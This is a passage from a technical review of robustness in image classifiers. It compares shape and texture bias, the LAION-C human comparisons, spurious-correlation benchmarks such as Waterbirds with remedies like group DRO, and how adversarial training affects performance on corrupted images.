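- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object. A network that adds up evidence from the whole picture therefore gets more evidence for the texture's category than for the shape's.
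- People answered by clicking on icons that show the outline of each category, which may have steered them towards shape when they were unsure.

They instead weakened one cue in an ordinary photograph and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shape, which is the shape of parts such as an ear or a wheel. They used a bilateral filter to smooth away fine texture while keeping strong edges, and converted the picture to greyscale to remove colour.

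Twenty people classified 800 photographs from the same 16 categories, again after a fifth of a second. They chose from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons and could also answer "not clear". The table gives accuracy as a share of each observer's accuracy on the unaltered photographs, which was between 93% and 97% for all of them:

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
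|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The two ResNet-50 models have the same architecture, so the rise from 28% to 62% comes from training, which supports Hermann and colleagues' view. CLIP is closest to people. With modern training, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, do about as well as the vision transformer, but two other convolutional networks, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, keep less than a quarter of their accuracy when local shape is disrupted.

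The finding that the basic ResNet-50 depends on local shape more than texture is less secure, because the two alterations were not equally strong. By the researchers' measures, the bilateral filter left about half of the texture in a picture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A stronger filter might have hurt the network's performance much more. Shuffling also adds false edges where the pieces meet. Comparing people with networks on the same alteration avoids the problem of unequal strength, and the gap there is large (76% against 28%).

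Two other choices affect the numbers. The researchers counted a network's answer only if the network gave it a probability above 50%. Accepting the top answer regardless raises the 28% to 36% and the 62% to 67%. They also selected most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 was very confident about them. When they repeated the test on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, reducing texture left only 62% of the original accuracy in the average category, perhaps because texture helps tell similar categories apart, such as breeds of dog. Disrupting local shape left 24%.

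The useful cues also depend on the task. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models on medical and aerial images and found that the medical models tended to rely more on colour and the aerial models more on texture. Farmland has no characteristic outline, so its repeated pattern is a core feature, and a network that ignored texture would be worse at recognising farmland.

### How both experiments can be right

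Part of the explanation is that the two experiments measure different things. Cue conflict measures which cue determines the answer when the two disagree, while suppression measures how well a network performs without one of them. A network may follow the more conspicuous cue even if it could perform well without it.

This is probably not the whole explanation. If texture usually outweighs shape when the two conflict, and the network simply adds up the evidence, it should perform better without shape than without texture. But the basic ResNet-50 performed better without texture than without shape.

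The teams also define texture differently, and they may have given different names to the same behavior. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues used photographs of many copies of the object side by side as the texture, so their "bottle texture" consists of bottles. Transferring it onto an airplane can leave pieces of bottle all over the picture. A network that relies on small, distinctive parts will then answer "bottle", which counts as a texture answer in the cue-conflict experiment. The same network will fail when a 6 by 6 shuffle cuts through those parts, which Burgert and colleagues count as reliance on local shape.

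A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues also supports the objection about backgrounds. When they filled only the object's outline with texture and left the background white, the networks preferred texture less strongly, though people still preferred shape.

People kept 97% of their accuracy when the 3 by 3 shuffle broke up the outline, which suggests they don't depend on it. They favour shape when the cues conflict, but they seem able to use whatever is left when one cue is missing.

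### Whether shape bias predicts robustness

Geirhos and colleagues suggested that people cope well with distorted images because they rely on shape, which noise, rain and snow disturb less than texture. Their results on ImageNet-C give this only partial support. Training on both ordinary and stylized pictures reduced a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3. But the network trained only on stylized pictures had an error of 77.3, despite a shape bias of 81%. It did better than the ordinary network on noise and worse on most kinds of blur. It was also less accurate on undamaged photographs (60.2% against 76.1%), which raises its corruption error and makes the comparison somewhat unfair.

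In Hermann and colleagues' table, accuracy on sketches similarly rose with shape bias at first, then stayed between 30% and 31% as shape bias rose from 48.7% to 62.2%. Burgert and colleagues also cite work in which stylized pictures improved robustness independently of shape bias, and work in which neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicted generalisation. Stylized pictures may help mainly because they add variety to the training data, as other augmentations do.

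The way shape bias is calculated is another reason for caution. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model which names the shape for 8% of images and the texture for 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a model which names the shape for 80% and the texture for 20%. A model's shape bias can therefore rise just because it gets worse at recognising textures. That was not the main reason shape bias rose in Hermann and colleagues' experiment, where the share of shape answers rose from 11.7% to 38.3%.

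Kim and colleagues also asked 88 people to identify the cues in the original images. The people's agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If people can't agree on what a texture shows, a network's failure to name it is weak evidence about the network's preferences.

They propose separate pictures for each cue, some containing only shape and others only texture. A model's sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the correct label's position in the model's full ranking of answers. A correct label ranked first scores 1, one ranked second scores ½, and one ranked hundredth scores 0.01.

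They tested 32 differently trained ResNet-50 models on these pictures, and those more sensitive to both shape and texture tended to be more accurate on ImageNet. The old images had given contradictory results. Among models with the same architecture but different training, those that preferred texture were more accurate, but preferring shape went with higher accuracy among models with different architectures and the same training.

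The two tests also give different results for adversarial training. On the old images, it increased the preference for shape more than methods designed to do so, but on the new ones it had no significant effect on preference and did not make models more sensitive to either cue. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that their test is better because they had expected adversarial training to have no such effect, but that reasoning is partly circular. They also measured accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so their results do not show whether sensitivity to either cue helps under distribution shift.

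### LAION-C and the disappearing human advantage

*Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Temme and colleagues, 2018), cited in *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), found that people far outperformed networks on distorted images. A 2021 follow-up by Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, *Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision*, reported that the gap was narrowing.

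Newer models do well on ImageNet-C, possibly because they have trained on similarly damaged images. Li and colleagues easily found noisy, blurred and compressed pictures in LAION, a huge public collection of web images that developers use for training. They also measured how far each benchmark is from LAION, using the statistics of image features from a CLIP model. The distance was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their new benchmark, LAION-C.

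LAION-C has six distortions, which Li and colleagues designed to be rare even on the web:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar colour.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- **Glitched** shifts strips of the picture sideways and separates the colour channels.
- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares.
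- **Geometric shapes** covers the picture with circles, stars and squares.
- **Stickers** covers it with small patches of other photographs.

Each distortion has five strengths, and the pictures belong to 16 broad categories. Nineteen students classified 11,400 of the pictures in a darkened room. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on an icon, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Their practice round used other distortions, so they could not learn the test distortions in advance.

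| Accuracy | Average | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 47.0% | 50.8% | 43.6% | 71.0% | 53.1% | 34.3% | 29.1% |
| Best person | 55.2% | 58.0% | 55.3% | 78.7% | 63.4% | 40.4% | 35.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9% | 28.0% | 18.8% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 21.2% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 42.8% | 45.4% | 65.1% | 80.1% | 54.2% | 36.5% |
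| EVA-02 (large vision transformer) | 66.8% | 53.6% | 58.2% | 78.2% | 93.6% | 76.4% | 40.6% |
| EVA-G (giant vision transformer) | 67.5% | 48.8% | 53.6% | 70.8% | 97.2% | 81.0% | 53.4% |

The best models match or beat the best people overall, and their lead comes from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. On the first three distortions, the best person and the best model score within about five points, and people beat every model on the strongest version of vertical lines. Each student saw only two distortions, so the "best person" row probably combines several people. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

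This is good evidence that networks no longer fail on every unfamiliar distortion, but on some pictures the models may not be recognising the object at all. The strongest stickers cover about 92% of it, and Li and colleagues suspect that models use the background that is still visible. With only 16 possible answers, a patch of water makes "boat" and "fish" much more likely. Relying on the background can produce a correct answer in this test, but it would fail on a boat in a car park.

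The test conditions also limit what the human scores mean. The cue-conflict experiment showed each image for a fifth of a second, followed by noise, so it measured people's first impressions. LAION-C allows more time, but still far less than labellers had on ImageNetV2, where their accuracy hardly dropped. With broad categories, people don't have to learn 118 breeds of dog, but the test also leaves out the fine distinctions on which networks might have an advantage. In a forced choice, a lucky guess counts the same as a confident identification.

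### Why equal accuracy does not mean equal errors

A person and a network can both be right 80% of the time and fail on completely different pictures. Error consistency measures how much their failures overlap, beyond the overlap that their accuracies would produce by chance. Let pₒ be the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a and b and their errors are independent, the expected share is pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Error consistency is then

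κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

With two observers who each get 80 of 100 pictures right, pₑ = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68:

| Pictures that both get wrong | Share on which they agree (pₒ) | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 80% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 68% | 0 |
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 |

The measure does not distinguish between the observers' wrong answers, so mistaking a cat for a dog and mistaking it for a bottle count as the same error.

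On LAION-C, error consistency between models and people ranged from about 0 to 0.45. Li and colleagues note that earlier work found similar values for older models, so large gains in accuracy have not made networks' errors much more like people's. They conclude that the best models use different strategies from people, which fits the models' much higher accuracy than people on pictures where the object is almost hidden.

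Two observers can have a positive κ without sharing a strategy, because some pictures are harder for everyone. Suppose both get every easy picture right and half of the hard ones, with independent errors on the hard ones. If half the pictures are hard, both have 75% accuracy and κ is 0.33. Low values are also difficult to interpret without knowing how consistent people are with each other. Li and colleagues could not measure this because they had only one person's answer for each picture.

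## Experiments with planted spurious correlations

Comparing networks with people gives only indirect evidence of which features a network relies on, because many features in an ordinary photograph could explain the same answer. Some researchers therefore build datasets in which they choose the spurious feature. They know whether that feature predicts the right or wrong label for each image, so they can measure accuracy on the two groups separately. They can also control how strong the correlation is.

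### Waterbirds and Colored MNIST

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced Waterbirds, the best-known dataset of this kind. Each image shows a bird pasted onto a background of land or water, and the task is to say whether it is a landbird or a waterbird. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the bird. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trained a ResNet-50 on these images with ERM, starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and tested it on new images from each of the four groups:

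| Group | Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.7% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 77.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 57.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 93.6% |

The lowest of these figures, 57.3%, is the network's worst-group accuracy. If the groups kept their training proportions, its average accuracy would be 97.0%, which would hide the problem. The network doesn't rely on the background alone, or it would misclassify nearly every bird in the two rare groups.

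In Colored MNIST, a more extreme example, the colour of handwritten digits predicts the label in training, but this relation reverses in the hardest test. If colour matches the label for 90% of training images and 10% of test images, a classifier that uses only colour falls from 90% accuracy to 10%, whereas it would fall only to 50% if colour stopped predicting the label.

### Why ordinary training takes the shortcut

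*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) treats shortcuts like these as cases of one general problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) cites classifiers that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph and wolves by the snow behind them.

Simplicity bias is part of the explanation. Shah and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Delzer and Bender, found that networks tend to rely on simple features and ignore more complex ones. The colour of a background is simpler than the shape of a bird, so a network is likely to learn the colour first.

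Learning the background first slows learning about the bird. Suppose a model has one weight for the bird and one for the background, and trains with the logistic loss. Each image then pushes the bird weight up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. At the start, p is 0.5 for all 4,795 training images, so the total push is about 2,398. Once the model predicts from the background with 95% confidence, p is 0.95 for the 4,555 images where background and bird match and 0.05 for the other 240. The total push falls to 4,555 × 0.05 + 240 × 0.95 ≈ 456, about a fifth of its initial value, even though the model has not yet learned anything about the bird.

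This simple model would eventually learn to rely on the bird, because the bird predicts the label perfectly and the background does not. But a large network can also reduce the remaining loss by memorising the few images that contradict the shortcut. Delzer and Bender observed this when they trained a network to classify a small square as dark or bright, with the brightness of the background predicting the answer for 98% of the training images. The network classified every training image correctly, including those that contradicted the shortcut, yet its worst-group accuracy on new images was 1.8%.

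When the spurious feature was more complex (a person's gender, in a task of predicting hair colour), worst-group accuracy was 38.2%. This fits simplicity bias, though the two tasks also differ in their core features.

### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues' remedy, group distributionally robust optimization or group DRO, replaces the average loss of ERM with the average loss in the worst group:

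minimize over θ: max over g of (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here n_g is the number of training images in group g. No mixture of the four groups can have a higher average loss than the worst group, so a low value protects against any change in the groups' proportions. In practice, the algorithm trains on all groups at once and gives more weight to those whose loss has been high.

On its own, this does little for a large network. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a network that fits its training data perfectly has almost no loss in any group, so there is no worst group left to improve, and its errors appear only on new images. They therefore penalised large weights more strongly or stopped training early, which makes it harder for the network to memorise the minority images. With these changes, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 points on two image tasks and a language task, while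 average accuracy stayed high.

### Finding the minority images without group labels

Group DRO requires a group label for every training image, but often nobody has recorded the spurious feature or even noticed it. A 2021 method called Just Train Twice trains a first network, treats the images that network misclassifies as likely minority images, and gives them more weight when training a second network. The method has to identify these images early, before the first network memorises the whole training set. Kumar objects that researchers still need group labels, because they usually choose the stopping point using validation images that have them.

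Kumar instead uses a fully trained network, on the premise that it classifies majority images with a shared rule but has memorised minority images one by one, and that memorised predictions change more easily when an image is altered. The method blurs every training image by a fixed amount and flags those whose predicted class changes. It then splits each class into flagged and unflagged images and trains a new network, sampling equally from the four resulting sets.

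| Group | Flagged | Accuracy, balanced by flags | Accuracy, balanced by true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 7.3% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbird on water | 70.7% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 69.6% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 3.5% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, while using the true groups gave 85.8%. Only 169 of the 462 flagged images belonged to a minority group, but flagging a majority image does little harm because it only gives that image extra weight.

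The gain was 23.5 points for waterbirds on land but only 3.2 for landbirds on water. Class balance may partly explain the difference. Landbirds make up 77% of the training images, and drawing equally from the four sets cuts their share to half, which helps waterbirds on any background. Kumar did not test balancing the classes alone, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the blur. The results come from one dataset and one training run, with no comparison against other published methods.

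### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) keep the earlier layers of an ERM network fixed and retrain only the last one on a small set with the same number of images from each group. According to Delzer and Bender, a set a quarter the size of the training data was enough to match methods such as group DRO.

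Retraining the last layer can't create new features. If it removes the shortcut, the network must already have represented the bird as well as the background, and the old last layer gave the background too much weight. So a network can rely on a simple feature even when it has also learned the complex one. But some of the useful features may come from pretraining, because a network that starts from ImageNet has already been trained on many photographs of birds.

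### When two images decide

Delzer and Bender tested several remedies with much less data. On most of their datasets they had 800 training images and 200 validation images, with only 8 and 2 of these in each minority group. The table shows worst-group accuracy when the methods that need group labels had correct ones:

| Task and spurious feature | ERM | Last layer | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
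| Brightness of a square; background | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Hair colour; gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Tumour in tissue; hospital's staining | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) changes each image until the network's prediction flips. A teacher then judges whether the correct label has also changed. If it hasn't, the method adds the changed image to the training data. CFKD had the best average accuracy across groups in six of nine experiments.

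The comparison favours CFKD in some ways. Bender helped develop it, and its teacher was a network trained on balanced data. Group DRO started from a network that had already learned the shortcut, although researchers normally use it from the start of training. Last-layer retraining had to reuse images that the network had usually already fitted, which left almost no loss to learn from. This method did best on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group and the network had not yet fitted them all. Its poor results elsewhere are therefore weak evidence that the core features were missing.

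The problem with validation affects every method that needs tuning. A network that classifies half of a minority group correctly has a one in four chance of getting both of the group's validation images right, so a search over many settings is likely to find some that score well by luck. One method in the study removes the spurious feature from the network's internal representation at a chosen layer. In one version of the hair-colour task, validation accuracy was highest when the method did this at the first layer, but test accuracy was highest at the sixth.

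### DomainBed and the strength of ordinary training

Domain generalization methods train a model on data from several sources, called domains, so that it will work on a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ERM with eight such methods on seven datasets, using a testbed called DomainBed. They gave every method the same network architectures, data augmentation and number of tuning attempts, and trained 45,900 networks in total. No method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one percentage point.

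One of the eight methods, invariant risk minimization (IRM), looks for features on which the same final classifier works best in every training domain. Its results depended on which images the researchers used to choose its settings:

| Validation images from | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
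| Test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM did much better than ERM on Colored MNIST, but only when the researchers tuned it on images from the test domain, which a developer wouldn't have. Tuning on validation images from the training domains selects settings that use colour, because colour still predicts the label there. On the other six datasets, ERM was 1.8 points better on average, even with test-domain tuning.

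Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not claim that ERM is unbeatable. They question whether some of the datasets are reasonable tests, since nobody has shown that a network trained only on photographs should be able to recognise cartoons. They also note that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain probably changes how images look without changing how they relate to labels. DomainBed therefore provides little evidence about planted correlations, which fits the argument that standard benchmarks can miss harmful correlations. Its results also do not contradict the gains from group DRO on Waterbirds, because its groups were whole domains instead of combinations of label and background.

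Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, argue that a single accuracy figure doesn't show why a method failed. The features may not separate the classes in the new domain, or they may separate them but the final classifier misplaces the boundary between them. On Colored MNIST, most methods made the features similar across the training domains but not in the test domain. On the Camelyon17 tumour images, making the features more similar across hospitals made them less useful in new hospitals. Galstyan and colleagues suggest keeping a rich set of features and improving the classifier on top, much as last-layer retraining does.

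### Shortcuts in vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, train on far more varied data than Waterbirds, so researchers can't easily list the correlations the models may have learned. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and kept those where a misleading feature seemed responsible, such as an umbrella in a sunny scene that makes a model answer "rainy". To check, they generated images with and without each feature, and kept the 124 correlations for which at least one of three models did at least 30 points worse with the feature.

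None of the 15 models tested scored above 37.9% on the original images, which is below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The same models scored 64% to 85% on ordinary questions. Choosing questions that GPT-4o had failed partly explains the low scores, much as filtering lowered scores on ImageNet-A. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on generated images containing misleading features and tested them on correlations absent from the fine-tuning data:

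| Model | Misleading images, before | After | Ordinary images, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 41.6% | 80.0% | 73.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.2% | 78.4% | 81.2% | 67.2% |

They conclude that models can learn a general skill of avoiding shortcuts, and that the drop in performance on ordinary images shows how much the models had relied on shortcuts. Another explanation is that the models learned a new shortcut. The most obvious answer was always wrong in the fine-tuning images, so a model could do well by avoiding it, which would hurt performance on ordinary questions. Mixing ordinary images into the fine-tuning data recovered about half of the drop but gave up some of the gain.

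### How often this happens

An experiment with a planted correlation shows that a network can take a shortcut, but not how often networks do so on natural data. The researchers chose the 95% match between birds and backgrounds, and a weaker correlation might have done little damage. Natural cases exist, including shortcuts in hospital data. Nobody planted the correlation between size and maturity in the follicle images, for instance, and ERM misclassified over half of its worst group.

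In the SpuriVerse study, GPT-4o got 11,225 of 55,911 questions wrong, and Yang and colleagues confirmed a misleading feature in 124 of those errors, or about 1%. The true share could be much higher, because GPT-4o first guessed which of its errors came from spurious features, and people reviewed only those. The search also covered only wrong answers, so it could not find shortcuts that led to correct ones.

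## Does adversarial training help or hurt under natural shift?

Adversarial training changes which features a network relies on, which may alter how well it handles fog, new backgrounds or drawings. It has helped in some experiments and hurt in others, depending mainly on the size of the perturbation budget and the kind of shift.

### Conflicting results on corrupted images

Rusak and colleagues tested two adversarially trained ImageNet networks that other groups had published. Both were about ten points less accurate on ImageNet-C than ordinary networks of the same size, but the effect varied greatly from one corruption to another:

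| Accuracy | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, adversarial | ResNet-152, ordinary | ResNet-152, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 corruptions | 39.2% | 29.1% | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| Fog | 45.8% | 5.8% | 49.1% | 4.6% |
| Contrast | 39.1% | 7.8% | 42.8% | 9.3% |
| Defocus blur | 38.7% | 21.4% | 45.1% | 22.1% |
| Snow | 32.5% | 24.4% | 38.7% | 42.0% |
| Pixelation | 44.8% | 53.4% | 50.5% | 54.1% |

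Fog and contrast account for about half of the average loss. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was also less accurate on clean photographs (60.5% against 75.2%), so we would expect it to do worse on corrupted ones too.

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) object that such comparisons use ready-made models, whose developers had chosen the budget to resist attacks. They instead trained small networks with a range of budgets. On CIFAR-10-C, ordinary training gave 74.5% accuracy, adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 gave 82.7%, and the usual budget of 8/255 gave 73.8%. A larger budget reduces accuracy on clean images more, and past a certain point this loss outweighs the benefit on corrupted images. A tuned ℓ2 budget raised accuracy slightly further, to 83.4%.

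The gain nearly vanished on larger photographs. On ImageNet-100, which keeps every tenth ImageNet category, accuracy on corrupted images was 47.5% with ordinary training, 47.7% with the best ℓ∞ budget and 48.4% with the best ℓ2 budget. So a small budget avoids the losses that Rusak and colleagues found, but the eight-point gain may be particular to CIFAR-10. Training at 1/255, the best setting for corruptions, also protects a network much less against attacks than training at 8/255 does.

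Small budgets also brought the networks' confidence closer to their accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. The expected calibration error, which measures this gap, fell from 16.6% to 10.8% at 1/255. On ImageNet-100, it rose from 10.0% to 12.4% with the ℓ∞ budget but fell from 10.0% to 9.4% with the ℓ2 budget.

Kireev and colleagues also asked why adversarial training should do better than adding random noise during training. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on d pixel values nearly always has a length close to σ√d, which is about 2.8 for a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.05. Noise training therefore lowers the average loss at one distance from each image, with no guarantee for closer images, whereas adversarial training lowers the worst loss anywhere within its perturbation budget. A network trained with this noise on every image had its lowest loss at almost exactly that noise level and did worse on cleaner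 images.

Leaving half of each batch clean, as Rusak and colleagues had done, raised the noise-trained network's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%. That is better than adversarial training, though Gaussian noise is also one of the test corruptions. Accuracy on fog and contrast fell under every method in this comparison, including adversarial training with a small perturbation budget.

### The frequency account

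*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for why adversarially trained models have trouble with fog and contrast changes. Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Random noise and pixelation mostly affect the high frequencies relative to what a photograph normally contains, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect the low ones.

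Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, always with the same ℓ2 norm, and measured the errors. A normally trained network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained on noisy or adversarial images were far less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest. This suggests that both kinds of training teach a network to ignore fine detail and depend more on the coarse pattern, which fog and contrast changes disturb.

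If so, removing fine detail directly should have a similar effect. Yin and colleagues therefore trained another network behind a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies from every image:

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C | Ordinary | Noise | Adversarial | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 74.5% | 78.3% |
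| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% | 91.6% | 70.7% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 69.2% | 95.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 81.9% | 94.6% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 86.1% |

The filter helped and hurt on the same rows as adversarial training, which is good evidence for the account. AutoAugment, which uses much more varied operations, mostly avoided the trade-off, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast operations.

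In the same experiment, whether adversarial training appeared to help depended on the measure. Average accuracy on corrupted images rose by nearly four percentage points, but the mean corruption error, calculated with the ordinary network as the baseline instead of AlexNet, worsened from 100 to 108. This measure divides a network's error on each type of corruption by the baseline's error, so extra mistakes on mild corruptions count heavily. For example, the ordinary network misclassified 5% of images with altered brightness and the adversarially trained one 13%, which more than doubled the corruption error for brightness.

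The account works less well for low frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that matched the strength of fog at every frequency. This should have protected the network against fog, but accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can ignore high frequencies, because photographs hold little of their information there, but not low ones. Fog also lays a connected, cloudy pattern over the image, which random noise lacks even when its frequency spectrum is the same.

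Adversarial examples also involve more than fine detail. The changes that fooled the ordinary network were spread across all frequencies, while those that fooled the adversarially trained one were concentrated in the low frequencies, so a defence that only removes fine detail leaves many attacks possible. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, report that which frequencies a network is sensitive to depends on its dataset, architecture and training method, so the pattern in the table, which comes from a single architecture, may differ in other settings.

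### Video frames and drawings

Neighbouring video frames differ slightly, much as an adversarial example differs from its original, so we might expect adversarial training to help with this natural shift. Taori and colleagues used two sets of such frames. For each chosen frame, they counted a model's worst answer among that frame and up to ten neighbours on either side.

Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set and 4.9 on the other. But they were less accurate to begin with, and the ResNet-50 models among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7 points. The ordinary network would have given more correct answers on video. EfficientNet-L2, which used extra data instead of adversarial training, had both high accuracy and an effective robustness of 2.4 and 7.4 points.

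Adversarial training did better on ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, toys and other renditions. One adversarially trained model with denoising layers had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on this set and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. The ResNet-152 that failed almost completely in fog also had denoising layers. Both results make sense if adversarial training makes models rely less on fine texture, which drawings lack, and more on coarse structure, which fog obscures.

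### Why resisting an attacker can favour spurious features

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can make a model rely more on spurious features, such as backgrounds, and prove this in a simple setting.

They consider a linear model that predicts a number Y from features X. The features follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ, and Y = ⟨X, θ*⟩ + W, where W is Gaussian noise with variance σ_w². The true weights θ* are zero on every spurious feature, so those features matter only through their correlation with core ones. The adversarial loss of a model with weights θ is the expected squared error after the worst change δ within the budget:

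L(θ) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of (Y − ⟨X + δ, θ⟩)² ]

Let r = Y − ⟨X, θ⟩ be the error before the attack. The attacker can shift the prediction by at most ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 (this is Hölder's inequality), and will choose the direction that makes the error larger. The inner maximum is therefore (|r| + ε‖θ‖_q)². Since r is Gaussian with mean zero and variance

σ_θ² = (θ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ*) + σ_w²

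the average of |r| is √(2/π) σ_θ, and expanding the square gives

L(θ) = σ_θ² + 2√(2/π) ε σ_θ ‖θ‖_q + ε²‖θ‖_q²

The best weights are θ* when there is no attacker (ε = 0). Under attack, weights with a slightly worse fit but a smaller ‖θ‖_q can have a lower loss, and using spurious features can help reduce that norm.

Suppose, as an invented example, that Y is simply the value of one core feature, and that a spurious feature is almost identical to it in training. Weights of 1 and 0 on the two features then predict almost exactly as well as ½ and ½. If the spurious feature is instead about three times as large as the core one, weights of 0 and ⅓ also work. The table gives ‖θ‖_q, which is how far the attacker can move the prediction per unit of budget:

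| Weights (core, spurious) | ℓ1 attacker | ℓ2 attacker | ℓ∞ attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ½, ½ (same scale) | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 0, ⅓ (spurious three times larger) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

An ℓ2 attacker must divide one budget among the features, so a model that spreads its weight over the core and spurious features is harder to attack. An ℓ∞ attacker can move every feature by the full ε, so spreading the weight doesn't help by itself. Using the spurious feature still helps if it is larger than the core one, because the same ε then changes it proportionally less. If the spurious feature later becomes unrelated to the core one, a model that uses only the core feature is unaffected, while models that shifted weight to the spurious feature have replaced some or all of their signal with noise.

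Moayeri and colleagues confirmed this numerically with two core features and three spurious ones. For ℓ1 and ℓ2 attackers, the share of squared weight on spurious features grew with the attack budget. For ℓ∞ attackers, it grew only when the spurious features were scaled up. When the spurious correlations broke, models that used all the features were consistently more vulnerable than models that used only the core ones. The proof assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, as an animal and its background roughly do. It also concerns the ideal loss rather than what a network learns from a finite sample.

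### Tests on twenty networks

Moayeri and colleagues tested whether real networks behave this way. They used five datasets to compare ordinary ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 models with ones adversarially trained on ImageNet at five ℓ2 and five ℓ∞ perturbation budgets each.

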